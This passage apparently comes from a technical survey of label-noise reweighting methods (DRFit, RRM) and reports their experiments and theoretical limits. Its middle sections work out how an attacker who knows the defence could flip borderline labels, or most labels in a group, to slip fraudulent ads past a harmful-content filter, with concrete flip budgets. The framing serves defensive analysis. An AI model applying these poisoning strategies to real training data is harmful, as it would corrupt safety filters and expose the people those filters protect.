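For their first experiment, Zetterqvist and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of eight units to tell handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The network was too small to overfit much on clean data, so they again left out the complexity penalty. They ran 100 trials at each of three noise settings: 20% of labels flipped in each class, 30% in one and 10% in the other, and 40% in one and none in the other. Without reweighting, test accuracy fell as the network learned the wrong labels, but with DRFit it stayed high. At 30% and 10% noise, the weights separated wrong labels from correct ones almost perfectly, and most of the mislabelled digits that DRFit missed looked ambiguous.

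The second experiment used a larger convolutional network and photographs of cars and planes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The baseline here was ridge, the complexity penalty on its own. The table gives mean test accuracy at the end of training and at its peak.

| Wrong labels in each class | DRFit, end | DRFit, peak | Ridge, end | Ridge, peak | Ridge runs that crashed |
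|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.948 | 0.955 | 9% |
| 20% / 20% | 0.902 | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 38% |
| 30% / 10% | 0.909 | 0.919 | 0.838 | 0.918 | 38% |
| 40% / 0% | 0.915 | 0.928 | 0.821 | 0.928 | 24% |

At the end of training, DRFit is 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the ridge network whenever there is label noise, and it loses almost no accuracy when there is none. Their peak accuracies are practically the same, so a ridge network stopped at the right moment would have done as well. With DRFit, the stopping point matters much less, which is useful because finding the right one takes reliable test data.

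The accuracies leave out crashed runs, in which accuracy soon dropped to 50% and stayed there. Leaving them out favours ridge, because no DRFit run crashed. Counting the crashed runs at 50% would lower ridge's final accuracy at 20% noise from 0.829 to about 0.70. But anyone training a real classifier would notice such a crash and start again.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the weights. With 40% noise in one class, the best α was 3.2, close to the 3.0 chosen for clean data. At that strength, even a badly fitted label keeps much of its weight, as in the earlier class of five examples. But the best λ was more than twice the value chosen for ridge alone. Zetterqvist and colleagues describe their tuning as coarse and note that performance wasn't very sensitive to α.

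Most of these tests used the true noise proportions to set ρ. DRFit still beat ridge when every ρ was set to 1 instead.

The weights could also be used to detect wrong labels. When each example's weight was averaged over all 100 runs, a suitable cut-off correctly identified more than 90% of the wrong labels and more than 90% of the correct ones. Its usefulness depends on the noise rate. If both rates were 90% and 20% of the labels were wrong, about 70% of the flagged examples would be real errors. In a set of 100,000 texts with 2,000 wrong labels, the same cut-off rates would flag 1,800 wrong labels and 9,800 correct ones.

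The last experiment used all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 40% of the labels in each class wrong. A pretrained network, VGG16, turned the images into features, and only a small network on top of it learned from the labels. DRFit had a test accuracy of 0.804, against 0.798 for ridge and 0.766 for Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels. These are averages over five runs, and DRFit's 0.6-point lead over ridge is too small to mean much. None of the three methods overfitted, probably because the fixed features were already good, so there was little overfitting for reweighting to prevent.

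### RRM on images and text

Chen and colleagues tested RRM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, a standard deep network, trained directly on the images. They replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels with randomly chosen wrong ones and gave RRM the exact percentage. The table shows mean test accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Training loss | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9 | 87.0 | 81.9 |
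| Cross-entropy with RRM | 92.2 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| Squared error | 91.8 | 89.4 | 86.3 |
| Squared error with RRM | 93.0 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.6 |

With cross-entropy, the benefit grows from 2.3 points to 6.6 as the noise increases. Generalised cross-entropy is the fairest comparison, since it amounts to DRFit without the constraint on class totals. At 30% noise, it does better than RRM with cross-entropy and about as well as RRM with squared error. So a suitable loss function also provides most of RRM's gain over ordinary training. With absolute error, RRM helped at 20% noise and hurt at 10% and 30%, but those results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

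When Chen and colleagues set the noise estimate five percentage points too high, RRM with squared error lost only 0.1 to 0.5 points and still beat squared error alone at every noise level. Larger overestimates caused larger losses. Chen and colleagues did not report results for estimates that were too low, which is the more likely mistake for a defender who doesn't know there has been an attack.

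RRM's most striking results come from a version of MNIST with only three of the digits. With 60% of the labels wrong, RRM raised accuracy from 77% to 96% when the model was trained with cross-entropy. With 65% wrong, it raised accuracy from 45% to 87% when the model was trained with squared error. This is possible because the errors are random. Even with 65% of labels wrong, 35% of the zeros are still labelled zero, while each of the two wrong digits gets only 32.5%, so the correct label remains the most common by a small margin throughout the data. An attacker with the same number of flips could give all the mislabelled zeros the same wrong label, which would then outnumber the correct one almost two to one.

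With only two classes, the margin disappears sooner. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, RRM made no real difference at 25% noise and raised accuracy by two points at 40%. At 45%, its best accuracy at any point in training was higher than ordinary training's (82.6% against 81.1%), but the model selected using validation data was worse (76.9% against 80.7%). RRM also improved results on toxic comments with random label errors.

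### Wrong labels from a confusion matrix

Chen and colleagues also ran a test in which the wrong labels were plausible. They took an imperfect digit classifier and recorded how often it confused each digit with every other digit. They picked a percentage of the MNIST training images at random and drew a wrong label for each from this confusion matrix. A relabelled five, for example, became a three 63% of the time and never a two.

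The test combined these labels with adversarial training, a common way to make a network resistant to manipulated inputs. At every training step, the algorithm altered the images slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. Without reweighting, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 96.5% with clean labels to 60% with 10% noise and 32% with 20% noise. With RRM, it was 88% with 10% noise and 92% with 20% noise. On test images altered at full strength, RRM was 2 to 7 points less accurate than training without reweighting. Every network in this test trained on altered images, so the test doesn't show how much RRM helps against confusion-matrix noise alone.

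Only the altered images are adversarial, and the defender alters them. The labels are still random in the sense that matters for reweighting, because chance decides which images get a wrong label, and the wrong label depends only on the true digit. A five that looks like a three is no more likely to be labelled "three" than a clear five. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about 80% are right among fives in every style of handwriting, and a network that has learned the general pattern will give the wrong ones a high loss. An attacker would choose the images as well as the labels, and could relabel most of the fives in one style while leaving the rest alone.

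### Errors that depend on the example

To simulate errors that cluster on difficult examples, researchers usually give each example its own probability of receiving each wrong label, then draw a label at random using those probabilities. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) does this to test a method that combines reweighting with label correction. Several recent studies have examined how reliably low loss indicates a correct label with such errors, though most tested methods related to DRFit and RRM rather than those two themselves.

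Results are encouraging at moderate noise. In the degraded-image tests by Islam and colleagues, simulated snow made 19% of the labels wrong. With those labels on the original images, ordinary training reached 78.9% accuracy, and Co-Teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, reached 84.3%. Severe degradation causes problems because it shifts the labels of many classes into a few. Grainy images of all sorts are labelled "frog", and blurred ones "cat". The wrong labels are then consistent enough for a network to learn them as a pattern.

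Loss can be a poor guide to which labels are wrong, even when errors depend only on the class. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained a small classifier on fixed features of 25,331 skin images in eight very unequal classes. The loss distributions for correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. With 20% uniform noise, the average loss was 1.36 for correct labels and 2.23 for wrong ones. If DRFit weighted two examples in one class with these losses at α = 1, the wrong label would get 42% of the correct label's weight. With 40% of labels moved to a similar-looking diagnosis, the average losses were 1.23 and 1.62, and the wrong label would get 68%.

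In that last setting, Co-Teaching did far worse than ordinary training. It misclassified every test image from three of the rarer classes, although its overall accuracy was 68%. This didn't happen on blood-cell images, which had more even class sizes. DRFit's constraint on class totals should give some protection against this failure, but Li and Wang did not test whether it does.

*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) proves that, under its training loss, a label loses its influence when the model confidently predicts a different class, much as in DRFit. The paper explicitly does not claim that the model recovers the true class probabilities, and this protection does not extend to a class in which every label is unreliable.

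There are stronger results for methods that learn the weights from a trusted set, a small set of examples with checked labels. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analyse a method that lowers an example's weight if learning from it would raise the loss on the trusted set. They prove that, for very wide networks, the weights of all wrong labels fall to zero and stay there until the network fits the trusted set almost perfectly. After that, the signal from the trusted set fades and wrong labels can regain weight, so training for too long is a risk here as well.

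The proof makes no assumption about how the wrong labels arose, but it does assume that the network treats two examples as similar if they share a class and dissimilar if they don't, possibly after a constant shift. This rules out the ambiguous examples on which honest labellers make most of their mistakes.

Another approach is to model the errors instead of down-weighting them. Guo, Yi and Wang (2026), in *Addressing both variable selection and misclassified responses with parametric and semiparametric methods*, let the chance of a wrong label depend on the features z. If μ(z) is the true probability of class 1, γ₁₀(z) the chance that a labeller misses it and γ₀₁(z) the chance of a false alarm, the recorded labels show class 1 with probability

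μ*(z) = γ₀₁(z) + [1 − γ₀₁(z) − γ₁₀(z)] μ(z).

They fit all three functions together, with a penalty on the model's coefficients, and prove that the estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, provided the assumed forms of the functions are right. DRFit has this kind of guarantee only for uniform flips. Their guarantee depends on a random subsample with true labels, because the recorded labels alone determine only μ*(z), which many combinations of true probabilities and error rates can produce.

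## Which labels would an attacker who knows the penalty flip?

DRFit gives little weight to labels that the model fits badly, so an attacker who knows the method will avoid flips that produce such labels. Two kinds of flip remain useful to the attacker. One is to flip borderline examples, where the false label is almost as plausible as the true one. The other is to flip most of the labels in a small group of similar examples, so that the model learns the false label as the rule and the few remaining true labels look like mistakes.

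Both strategies follow from the weight formula. The calculations below go beyond what Zetterqvist and colleagues published. They use toy models, so they show how an attack would work but not how much damage it would do to a real network.

### A two-level problem

Let S be the set of examples whose labels the attacker flips, out of n in total. The attacker's problem is to

maximise H(θ̂(S)) over all sets S with at most ηn members,

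where θ̂(S) stands for the parameters the defender ends up with after training on the altered labels, and H measures the harm, for instance the error rate on the texts the attacker wants the filter to miss. This is a two-level optimisation, because the attacker's choice is evaluated only after the defender has solved a minimisation problem of their own.

There are more than 10^2,400 ways to choose 1,000 labels out of 100,000, so attackers use approximations, such as the one-at-a-time search by Paudice and colleagues. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an attacker who can only flip labels, within a budget, but can use the model's gradients to choose which ones to flip.

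The weights drop out of DRFit's reduced objective, so the attacker doesn't have to anticipate them separately and can treat DRFit as ordinary training with an unusual loss function. Flipping a label moves the example from one class's inner sum to the other's and changes both class sizes by one.

Training may not reach the best solution. Li and colleagues give a formula for the curvature of tilted risk, the family of objectives that includes DRFit's. The curvature is a weighted average of the curvatures of the individual losses, plus the tilt multiplied by a measure of how much the examples' gradients differ. DRFit's tilt is negative, so differences between gradients reduce the curvature and can create several local minima. This could easily happen in a group of similar texts with contradictory labels.

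### Blatant and borderline flips

Suppose the attacker flips a single label, which barely changes the model or the class's normalising sum. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the false label, and let b again be 1/α. Under DRFit, the false label, like any other, pulls on the score in proportion to p^b(1 − p). In logistic regression, its pull on the parameters is its pull on the score times the example's feature vector.

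For α = 1.17, the value that worked best on cars and planes with 20% of labels wrong, b is 0.855 and the pull peaks at p = 0.46.

A flip also removes the true label, which pulled in the opposite direction with strength (1 − p)^b × p. In ordinary training, adding the new label contributes 1 − p and removing the true one contributes p, so every flip changes the total pull by 1, however implausible the new label is. Under DRFit, the change depends heavily on p, as the table shows for α = 1.17.

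| Probability of the false label | Its pull, ordinary training | Its pull, DRFit | Total change from the flip, ordinary training | Total change from the flip, DRFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.47 |

The penalty removes most of the effect of blatant flips. An attacker who marks a few scattered death threats as harmless gets about 3% of the effect those flips would have in ordinary training. Flipping the label of a borderline example keeps 55% of its effect, so one such flip has as much effect as almost 19 blatant ones.

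Hung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for γ-logistic regression. They derive the bias that wrong labels cause in the estimate. When γ is large, a wrong label contributes to this bias only if the model also predicts that label for the example. They rely on this result only for estimates close to the true one, but an attacker may be able to push the model towards a quite different solution.

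An example's pull on the boundary also depends on its feature vector. In logistic regression, p depends only on how far an example is from the boundary and on which side. An example close to the boundary can therefore have extreme features in other directions, which give it a large pull that the weight doesn't reduce. Flipping such examples can tilt the boundary if they all pull the same way. DRFit's main theorem excludes tilting because random errors favour no direction, but an attacker could flip only borderline texts that use a certain dialect or mention a certain product.

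The filter already had low confidence on borderline texts, so changing its decisions on them does limited harm, and the attacker needs many flips to move the boundary far. But these flips are hard to catch, like the ambiguous digits that DRFit missed, because a human checker may also find the false label reasonable. An attacker can use the whole flip budget on such texts, which random errors seldom affect.

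Keeping α secret would barely help the defender. The pull peaks at p = 0.46 when α = 1.17 and at p = 0.25 when α = 3, but a flip at p = 0.4 comes within 7% of the maximum in both cases.

### Flipping most of a group

A blatantly flipped label stands out only while the model predicts a different one. If the attacker flips the labels of many similar examples, the model may learn the false label from them, and the weights of those examples then rise.

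Take a group of nearly identical texts that the model can fit separately, meaning that it can change its output for them without changing it for anything else. Let A of them carry the false label and B the true one. If the model fits the rest of the data well and both ρ's are 1, the normalising factors are close to 1 and training settles where the pulls balance:

A × p^b × (1 − p) = B × (1 − p)^b × p.

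This is the equation that made DRFit overconfident about honestly ambiguous texts. For b below 1 (α above 1), it gives the odds of the false label as

p/(1 − p) = (A/B)^(1/(1 − b)).

In ordinary training b is 0, the exponent is 1, and the model learns the proportions of the labels in the group. At α = 1.17 the exponent is about 6.9. If the attacker has flipped 60% of the group, the odds of the false label are 1.5 in ordinary training and about 16 under DRFit, which is a probability of 0.94. DRFit gives the false labels a weight of about 0.95 and the true ones about 0.09, so it almost ignores the correct labels.

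When 40% of the labels are flipped, the same formula helps the defender. The odds of the false label fall to about 1 in 16, and the true and false labels swap weights, because reweighting amplifies the local majority whether or not it is right.

| Share of the group flipped | Probability of the false label, ordinary training | DRFit, α = 3 | DRFit, α = 1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
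| 51% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.84 | over 0.999 |

The same expression appears in the proof of DRFit's main theorem, with the overall shares of correct and wrong labels in place of A and B. It gives the score at which the effects of correct and wrong labels cancel. Random flips at a rate below one half leave correct labels in the majority everywhere, so the amplification restores the confidence lost to noise, but an attacker needs to reverse the majority in only one place.

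Other robust losses behave the same way. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed the loss that DRFit reduces to without its constraint on class totals. At the equivalent of b = 0.7, a setting they used on images, flipping 60% of the group's labels would produce odds of about 3.9 in favour of the wrong label. Their guarantee for errors that differ between classes requires the correct label to be more common than any particular wrong one, and the attacker breaks that condition within the group.

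*A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) studies a closely related family called α-loss, for which the best prediction is also a sharpened version of the label proportions. In *Being Properly Improper*, Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021) explain that corrupted data "twist" the probabilities a model learns and that a suitable loss can untwist them. But a single α applies to the whole dataset, and the exponent that untwists the probabilities where most labels are right makes them worse where most are wrong.

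### What the amplification costs the defender

If the filter blocks every text it scores as more likely harmful than not, the amplification doesn't change which texts in the group get through. The attacker has to flip just over half the labels with or without DRFit.

Many filters use a lower threshold, because missing a harmful text is worse than checking a harmless one. With the 15% threshold from the earlier examples, an attacker must flip 340 of the 400 investment advertisements (85%) to get them past a filter trained in the ordinary way. Under DRFit at α = 1.17, about 230 flips (0.23% of the dataset) are enough, so for this group the company would be better off without the defence.

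The figure of 230 flips already includes the effect of the class totals, which slightly favours the defender. When the true labels in the group lose weight, DRFit must restore the total for the class "harmful" by raising all the weights in that class, including those of the true labels in the group. With 240 of the 400 labels flipped and everything else fitted perfectly, this lowers the odds of the false label from 16 to about 11. If the defender also knows the true class proportions and sets ρ accordingly, the odds fall to about 6.5, and the attacker needs about 240 flips instead of 230 to pass the 15% threshold.

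A larger α also reduces the problem. At α = 3, with 60% of the labels flipped, the filter would still give the advertisements a 35% chance of being harmful and flag them. But a larger α also does less to counter ordinary labelling errors, which are the reason for using DRFit.

When α is below 1, the balance point becomes a tipping point. At α = 0.5 with 60% of the labels flipped, it lies at p = 0.4. If the model gives the false label a probability below 0.4 when reweighting starts, the weights drive that probability towards 0, even though most of the labels are false. If the probability starts above 0.4, the weights drive it towards 1.

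A short burn-in might therefore protect the advertisements, since the filter could still be scoring them based on what it has learned from other kinds of fraud. After a long burn-in, the filter has learned the group's proportions, so it starts at 0.6 and moves in the wrong direction. But stopping early isn't a safe remedy, because the same mechanism would make the filter's early mistakes permanent for an unusual group whose labels are all correct.

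RRM is more abrupt because it drops examples entirely. Suppose γ is 1, the smallest loss is close to zero, and the model has learned the proportions of labels in the group. RRM then drops any label to which the model assigns a probability below about 0.37. If the attacker has flipped less than 37% of the group, RRM drops all the false labels. Between 37% and 63% it drops nothing, and above 63% it drops all the true labels.

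Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) illustrate this kind of failure in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They trained logistic regression on three artificial groups of 20 points each, after adding 30 mislabelled points to one group, making 60% of that group's labels false. They then applied TRIM, a defence that repeatedly removes the points with the highest losses and retrains. The poisoned model fitted the false labels better than the true ones, so TRIM removed the correctly labelled points and made the attack more effective.

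### What the complexity penalty can stop

So far, the model could fit the group separately at no cost. The complexity penalty puts a price on this.

As a toy case, suppose the filter has one parameter u that affects only the investment advertisements, and everything else it has learned gives the false label a probability of about 0.05. Raising this probability to one half requires u to reach 3, where the complexity penalty pulls it back with a force of 3λ. At that point, each label in the group has a pull of about 0.28 under DRFit at α = 1.17. With 240 false labels and 160 true ones, the net pull towards the false label is therefore 0.28 × (240 − 160), or about 22. Any λ above about 7.4 outweighs this pull and keeps the false label's probability below one half.

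In ordinary training, each label has a pull of 0.5 at that point, so λ would have to be above 13.3. For values of λ in between, DRFit classifies the advertisements correctly and a model with only the complexity penalty doesn't. Combining the two penalties therefore helps, at least when the attacker has a modest majority and the filter has learned the right answer from other texts.

The net pull depends only on the difference between A and B. Eighty correctly labelled texts that contain a new kind of coded threat but otherwise look harmless would produce the same net pull as 240 false labels against 160 true ones. A λ large enough to stop the filter from learning the false rule would also stop it from learning the new threat. The defender cannot tell from the losses which of the two groups is correctly labelled.

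The λ that the defender needs also depends on how distinctive the group is. If the feature that marks the group is twice as strong, the parameter needs to move only half as far and the labels' gradient on it is twice as large, so the defender needs four times the λ. An attacker who can choose between groups will prefer one that the model can easily distinguish from the rest of the data.

### Finding groups that a model fits separately

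Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation poisoning, an attack meant to make a model misclassify one group of examples. Their attacker adds mislabelled examples instead of flipping existing labels, and doesn't know the exact training data but has a separate dataset of the same kind. They found candidate groups either by matching examples on known attributes, such as age and race, or by sorting examples into 100 clusters based on a neural network's internal representations.

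The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose on new examples from the targeted cluster. Each figure is an average over the five worst-hit clusters, so the error rate for a typical cluster would rise less.

| Data and model | One false label per two true ones | One per true label | Two per true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, small network | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 images, large network | 29 | 62 | 63 |
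| Faces, only the last layer trained | 9 | 13 | 34 |
| Faces, all layers trained | 24 | 39 | 43 |
| Film reviews, only the last layers trained | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Film reviews, all layers trained | 4 | 13 | 30 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy outside the five targeted clusters fell by only about 1.4 points when false and true labels were equally common. Clusters taken from the network's last layer were more vulnerable than clusters based on the raw images, which fits the idea that an attack works best on examples the model represents similarly. The attacker needs some knowledge of the model to find these examples. When Jagielski and colleagues found the clusters with a different network from the one under attack, the damage to the large CIFAR-10 model fell from 62 points to 16.

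In real networks, the majority rule appears to be a tendency rather than a sharp threshold. In these tests, error rates rose even where true labels outnumbered false ones two to one, and no group's accuracy fell to zero where false labels outnumbered true ones two to one. None of the tests used DRFit. If the toy formula is roughly right, DRFit would reduce the damage in the first column and increase it in the last.

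In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped existing labels, as a label poisoner would. One of their datasets consists of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, which they grouped by topic and label. With two false labels for every true one, the rise in error for a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists depended almost entirely on model size. Error rose by 2 points for the smallest language model, BERT Tiny, and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. In a group of 5,541 comments, error rose by 79 points on average, and model size made little difference.

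The smallest groups were hard to poison at any flip rate, with an average rise of only 4 points on the comments. Gupta and colleagues infer that the models did not generalise the false labels across such a group. This favours the defender, but the examples in each group share a topic and may have little else in common. A model would generalise false labels much more easily across hundreds of advertisements in nearly the same words.

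The difference between the two BERT models also fits the account of the complexity penalty. A small model, like one with a large λ, can't learn a special rule for 314 comments. A more flexible model can, and the same flexibility lets it learn rare but genuine patterns.

It isn't easy to tell in advance which groups are vulnerable. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked linear classifiers with a complexity penalty, targeting thousands of groups in artificial data and census records. Their attacker could invent new examples and choose their labels, whereas a label poisoner can only change the labels of existing examples. In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, the number of added examples needed to make the model misclassify half of a group ranged from just over 5% to almost 36% of the training set,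 depending on the group.

Rose and colleagues looked for the model that misclassified a group while fitting the clean data as well as possible, and compared its loss on the clean data with that of the clean model. The difference predicted how hard the group was to attack, whereas the group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it did not. If the difference was small, the attack was easy, because few examples outside the group conflicted with misclassifying it.

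With the normalising factors held fixed, DRFit caps the loss on any one example at α. At α = 1.17, a model that gives a correct label a probability of 0.01 incurs a loss of about 1.15, compared with 4.6 in ordinary training. DRFit therefore penalises a model less for getting the correct labels around the group badly wrong. The cap also applies to the attacker's false labels, so some groups may become easier to attack and others harder.

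An attacker with access to the training machine could also choose when to flip labels. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes malicious code that rewrites the labels of one cluster in memory during the last two passes through the data, and redirects almost the whole cluster to the attacker's chosen class. DRFit might do better against this attack than against one that starts earlier, because the model would already be confident about the cluster. The false labels would therefore start with very low weights, unless the code changed the weights too.

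A defender can't assume that a group is safe until half its labels have been flipped. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training labels, made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, or roughly 290 recordings, so the attacker had flipped only about one in six. This may be because the classifier didn't treat trucks as a separate group. If trucks and cars sound alike, correctly labelled cars add to the "car" labels among similar recordings, so the attacker needs to flip fewer truck labels to make "car" the local majority.

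## Can any weighting rule withstand worst-case labels?

The attacks on DRFit work because its weights depend only on the losses. A different formula might stop some of them, but for any rule that computes weights from features and recorded labels, there are cases in which a flip budget of η leaves the classifier wrong on at least a fraction η of all inputs.

### Two possible truths

Suppose 200 of the 400 investment advertisements are labelled "harmful" and 200 "harmless", and every other label in the dataset is correct. If the advertisements are fraudulent, an attacker has relabelled 200 of them as harmless. If they are legitimate, a competitor who wants them blocked has relabelled 200 of them as harmful. Both attacks change only 0.2% of the labels and produce the same dataset.

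DRFit, RRM and every other rule that uses only the dataset must therefore produce the same weights in both cases. A rule that gives near-zero weight to the 200 "harmless" labels removes the false labels if the advertisements are fraudulent, and the true ones if they are legitimate.

The general proof uses two possible truths, f and g, that disagree on a region holding a share 2η of the data and agree everywhere else. The recorded labels follow f on half of the region and g on the other half. If f is true, the attacker has changed the labels in the half that follows g. If g is true, the attacker has changed the labels in the half that follows f. Both attacks stay within the budget.

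Now take any classifier h trained on these labels. At each input in the region, f and g give opposite answers, so h must disagree with one of them. Adding up over the region gives

error of h if f is true + error of h if g is true ≥ 2η,

so at least one of the two errors is η or more.

If the inputs in the region are indistinguishable and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong on the whole region under one of the truths, which doubles the worst-case error to 2η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a randomized classifier can bring this back down to about η. A deterministic classifier can do about as well if no single input makes up much of the data. But for the advertisements, answering at random means letting half of the fraud through.

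The argument requires both truths to be plausible, so it fails if the defender can rule one out, for example with a few trusted labels in the region. Assuming that the truth is simple does not always rule one out. If the features have the same spread in every direction, as in a standard Gaussian distribution, two linear boundaries through the centre disagree on a share of the data equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. With a flip budget of 1%, an attacker can make two boundaries 3.6° apart indistinguishable. The defender's best choice is the boundary halfway between them, which is wrong on 1% of inputs whichever boundary is true.

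### Malicious, nasty and Massart noise

Learning theorists have studied such limits since the 1980s, for adversaries with different powers. In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, each example is selected at random with probability η, and the adversary can replace both the features and the label of the selected examples. Kearns and Li showed in 1988 that no learner with deterministic predictions can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) in this model.

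*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) also lets the adversary choose which examples to corrupt, after seeing the whole training set and knowing both the true classifier and the learning algorithm. This raises the limit to 2η. A restricted version, nasty classification noise, lets the adversary change only labels. It matches label poisoning by an attacker who knows the defence, except that the number of flips varies a little around the budget. The table gives the lowest errors that a learner can guarantee, according to Blanc.

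| What the adversary controls | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Features and labels of randomly selected examples (malicious noise) | η/(1 − η) | half of that |
| Features and labels of examples it chooses (nasty noise) | 2η | 1.5η, or η if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed |
| Only the labels of examples it chooses (nasty classification noise) | 2η | η |

In the worst case, an attacker who can only flip labels can do as much harm to a deterministic classifier as one who can also rewrite the training examples.

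A learner can reach the 2η limit without reweighting by choosing, from a set of classifiers that contains the true one, the classifier that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. The true classifier disagrees with at most a share η of the labels, so the chosen one does too. The two therefore disagree with each other on at most 2η of the examples. With enough data, nearly the same bound holds for new inputs, provided the set of classifiers isn't too complex. This learner counts every label equally, and no deterministic weighting rule can improve on its worst case.

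However, the guarantee covers only the overall error. With a flip budget of 1%, it allows an error of 2% in a dataset where only 3% of the texts are harmful.

Massart noise, which flips labels at random at a bounded rate, is much milder. The two-truths argument fails because only bad luck could split the labels in a region evenly. If each of the 400 advertisements has a 40% chance of a wrong label, the chance that wrong labels outnumber correct ones is less than 1 in 10,000. An attacker can guarantee that outcome by flipping 201 labels. Under Massart noise, more data makes a wrong majority less likely, so the right answer eventually emerges in every region. The survey *Noise in Classification* (2020) describes a polynomial-time algorithm whose error under this noise gets as close as desired to that of the best linear classifier, if the features are well behaved.

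### Finding the best classifier can be infeasible

Finding the linear classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Feldman and colleagues, and independently Guruswami and Raghavendra, proved that it is also hard to find a linear classifier that does noticeably better than guessing, even when another linear classifier fits almost all the labels. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends this result to learners that may use curved boundaries given by polynomials of any fixed degree.

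Tiegel (2022) shows in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* that, if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard, every efficient algorithm fails to do noticeably better than guessing on some dataset that a linear classifier fits almost perfectly. This holds even when the learner may output any kind of classifier, and even when the share of wrong labels shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

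Choosing which examples to corrupt can also matter more when the learner has limited computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare the malicious and nasty adversaries for efficient learners. If the learner must cope with any distribution of inputs, what is learnable under malicious noise is also learnable under nasty noise, with up to about η of additional error. For a known distribution, they construct problems where an efficient learner tolerates malicious noise at some rate but fails under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, or any smaller fraction. The construction relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and its adversary can change features as well as labels.

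These results mean that any proof that an efficient weighting rule works against labels chosen by an attacker has to assume something about the features. They don't show that real text is hard to learn from, because they concern specially constructed problems.

### Localisation and soft outlier removal

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) proves a strong guarantee under assumptions of this kind. A linear boundary through the origin must separate the true classes, and the features must follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the density is concave and the features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If an adversary changes a small share η of the labels, the paper's algorithm finds a linear classifier whose error is at most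 a constant times η, however many features there are.

The algorithm starts from a rough boundary and improves it in rounds. In each round it keeps only the examples in a narrow band around the current boundary, fits a new boundary to them that stays close to the old one, and then narrows the band. All the boundaries it could still choose agree on almost all examples outside the band. The new boundary only has to be roughly right inside the band, because the band holds a small part of the data.

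An attacker can concentrate the flips in the band. If η is 0.1% and the band holds 1% of the data, a tenth of the labels in the band may be wrong. As the band narrows further, this share rises until the fit no longer improves the boundary, which is why the final error is a multiple of η.

All the examples in the band have the same weight in this version. Awasthi and colleagues add unequal weights for malicious noise, where a single mislabelled example with enormous features could outweigh everything else. Their procedure, soft outlier removal, gives each example x_i a weight q_i between 0 and 1. The weights must average at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small number, and must satisfy

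(1/n) Σ_i q_i (w·x_i)² ≤ σ²

for every direction w close to that of the current boundary. In other words, the weighted data mustn't be more spread out in any of these directions than clean data would be. The algorithm looks for the direction with the largest weighted spread and adjusts the weights until no direction breaks the limit.

The constraint works because bad examples do the most damage when their features are large and point in the same direction, which also increases the spread in that direction. According to *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), the effect on the loss of any nearby classifier is comparable to finding and removing every bad example, even though the procedure doesn't have to identify them all.

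The weights don't depend on the labels. A label poisoner leaves the features unchanged, so equal weights already satisfy the constraint and there is nothing to remove. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) proves that the weighted algorithm also withstands nasty noise, which includes flips chosen after seeing the data. But against flips alone, the protection comes from the narrowing band and the well-behaved features rather than from the weights.

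DRFit gives the most weight to examples that the model already fits well, whereas localisation discards those examples once they are far from the boundary. Both make blatant flips nearly harmless but leave borderline flips with some influence. The difference is that Awasthi and colleagues can bound that influence, because their assumptions limit how many examples lie near the boundary and how far they spread along it.

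The same assumptions exclude the attack on the investment advertisements. A log-concave density has a single peak, but 400 texts with nearly the same wording form a separate clump. Real text contains many such clumps, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a filter like the one in the running example.

### Filtering on gradients

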